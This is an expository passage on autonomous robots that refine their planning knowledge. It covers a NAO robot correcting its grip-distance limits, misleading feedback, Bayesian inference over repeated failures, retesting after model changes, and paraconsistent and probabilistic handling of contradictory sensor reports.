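All these programs repair a file while the machine is idle. In *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots*, Jazzaa, McCluskey and Peebles (2025) had a physical robot correct its domain model as it worked. The robot, a small NAO humanoid, had to walk up to a table and grip a cup. It could reach the cup from 15 to 23 centimetres away, but the researchers deliberately set the upper limit in the domain model to 27 centimetres, so some plans had the robot stop too far from the table.

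The robot keeps a record of the distance and angle of every successful grip. After a failed one, it does the following:

1. It compares the failed grip with the record. Any value that has never occurred in a successful grip is a suspect.
2. It moves the suspect value one step towards the nearest value that has worked. If the grip failed at 24 centimetres and the nearest success was at 20, the new limit is 23.
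3. If the new value is already in the record of successes, something else probably caused the failure, so the robot rejects the change and goes back to its last confirmed limit.
4. Otherwise, it enters the new limit in the domain model as a temporary change and plans again. If a grip then succeeds at that value, it confirms the change.

Jazzaa and colleagues ran four experiments with different faults, each with 100 randomly generated tasks. Failures became less frequent as the robot adjusted its knowledge, and in the distance experiment it brought the limit back to 23 centimetres. How well it identified the causes of failure varied a great deal:

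| Fault in the domain model | Cases | Correct | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance range too wide | 65 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| Angle range too wide | 34 | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| No link between distance and angle | 39 | 25 | 7 | 7 |
| Both ranges too wide | 36 | 24 | 9 | 3 |

A missing link between two values is the most interesting fault, because each value can be normal by itself. From 15 centimetres away, the robot can grip a cup up to 25 degrees to one side, but from 20 centimetres it can manage only about 12. The robot could correct its angle limit for each distance because the designers had already recorded in its database that angle and distance were related.

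The robot therefore adjusted numbers in conditions that people had chosen. A rover with the same software could learn about the antenna only if it recorded the antenna's position with each transmission and could detect failed transmissions.

### Learning the wrong lesson

The NAO's camera measured distance poorly, so 23 centimetres appeared in the records of both successful and failed grips. When a grip failed at 23, the robot did not flag the distance as unusual and missed the cause. If the robot gripped a cup at 22 centimetres but recorded 26, that single bad reading would lead it to count 26 as a distance that works, and it would not treat the distance as a possible cause of later failures there. Jazzaa and colleagues warn that inaccurate feedback can lead to incorrect updates.

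A one-off event can also mislead a robot. Somebody might bump the table just as it reaches for the cup, or interference might block one of the rover's transmissions. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that transmit lacks a precondition and will therefore fail every time in the rover's present state. Otherwise, interference blocks one transmission in ten, independently. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a precondition is missing rises with each failure in a row:

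| Failures in a row | Chance of a missing precondition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 91% |

A rover that changed its domain model after one failure would usually be wrong to do so. Waiting for a third failure is safer if the failures are independent and harmless. If a single storm blocked all three attempts, the failures would not be independent, but they would still look like the result of a missing precondition.

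Lessons that make a robot too cautious are especially hard to undo. If the NAO lowered its limit to 19 centimetres by mistake, it would never try to grip from 21, so it would never learn that it could. A limit that is too generous causes failures, which the robot can learn from. Engineers can look for excessive caution by having the robot occasionally try an excluded action under supervision, when a failure would do little harm.

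### Testing again after each change

An edit that corrects one plan can break others, so engineers need to rerun the whole test suite after each change, including tests that seem unrelated to the fault. They also need to test the domain model together with the rest of the machine, because even a correct repair, such as adding the antenna precondition, can lead to plans that the safety bag blocks.

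A change can also invalidate work based on the old model. Adding a precondition can only remove plans, so the true cost of reaching the goal stays the same or rises. An admissible heuristic therefore remains admissible, and a proof that no plan exists remains valid. But removing a precondition may allow a plan with a lower cost. The heuristic may then overestimate the remaining cost, and an impossible task may become possible. Adding or removing effects can cause the same problems.

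Retesting takes time that a mission may not have, which is why Remote Agent flew its second experiment with a known deadlock still in its software.

### Acting on contradictory knowledge

A machine may have to act on contradictory statements until somebody repairs its knowledge. *On the reasoning of real word agents* treats such contradictions as inevitable for any agent with imperfect knowledge. They are a serious problem in classical logic, where anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose one sensor reports that the antenna is up and another that it is not. The first report implies that the antenna is up or the battery is empty. The second implies that the antenna is not up, so the battery must be empty, and the same argument would prove that the battery is full.

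A paraconsistent method of reasoning prevents a contradiction from spreading in this way. In an early version proposed by Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor in 1970, the system finds the largest parts of its knowledge that are free of contradiction and accepts only what follows from each of them. Suppose the rover also has a report that its battery is charged. One part contains this report and "the antenna is up", and the other contains the same report and "the antenna is not up". The rover can conclude that the battery is charged, but it draws no conclusion about the antenna.

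*Common-Sense Support for Autonomous and Robust Decision Making* (Daniel and Roy, 2009) proposed a version for spacecraft that uses probabilities. Each item of knowledge limits a probability, for example "the chance that there is life here is at least 80%". If no set of probabilities satisfies every item, the system chooses the set that comes closest, giving more weight to reliable sources. If several sets fit equally well, it chooses the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond the data.

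Suppose one camera's data put the chance of life at 80% or more and another's put it at 30% or less. If the cameras are equally reliable, the best compromise is 55%. If the system treats the second camera as completely reliable, the answer is 30%. The method also measures how inconsistent the knowledge is and how much each item contributes to the inconsistency. Engineers could use these measurements in the spacecraft's rules, for example to make it look again when its data conflict too much. But when two cameras are equally reliable, both items contribute equally, so the measurements don't show which camera is wrong.

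The proposal was theoretical, and Daniel and Roy reported no trials on a spacecraft. A compromise between two reports can also describe the world poorly. If one sensor indicates a 95% chance that the antenna is up and an equally reliable one indicates 5%, the result is 50%, although the antenna is either up or not. The 50% estimate is still useful because it shows that the rover can't rely on the antenna being up. The rover can command the antenna to rise before transmitting, which does no harm if it is already up.
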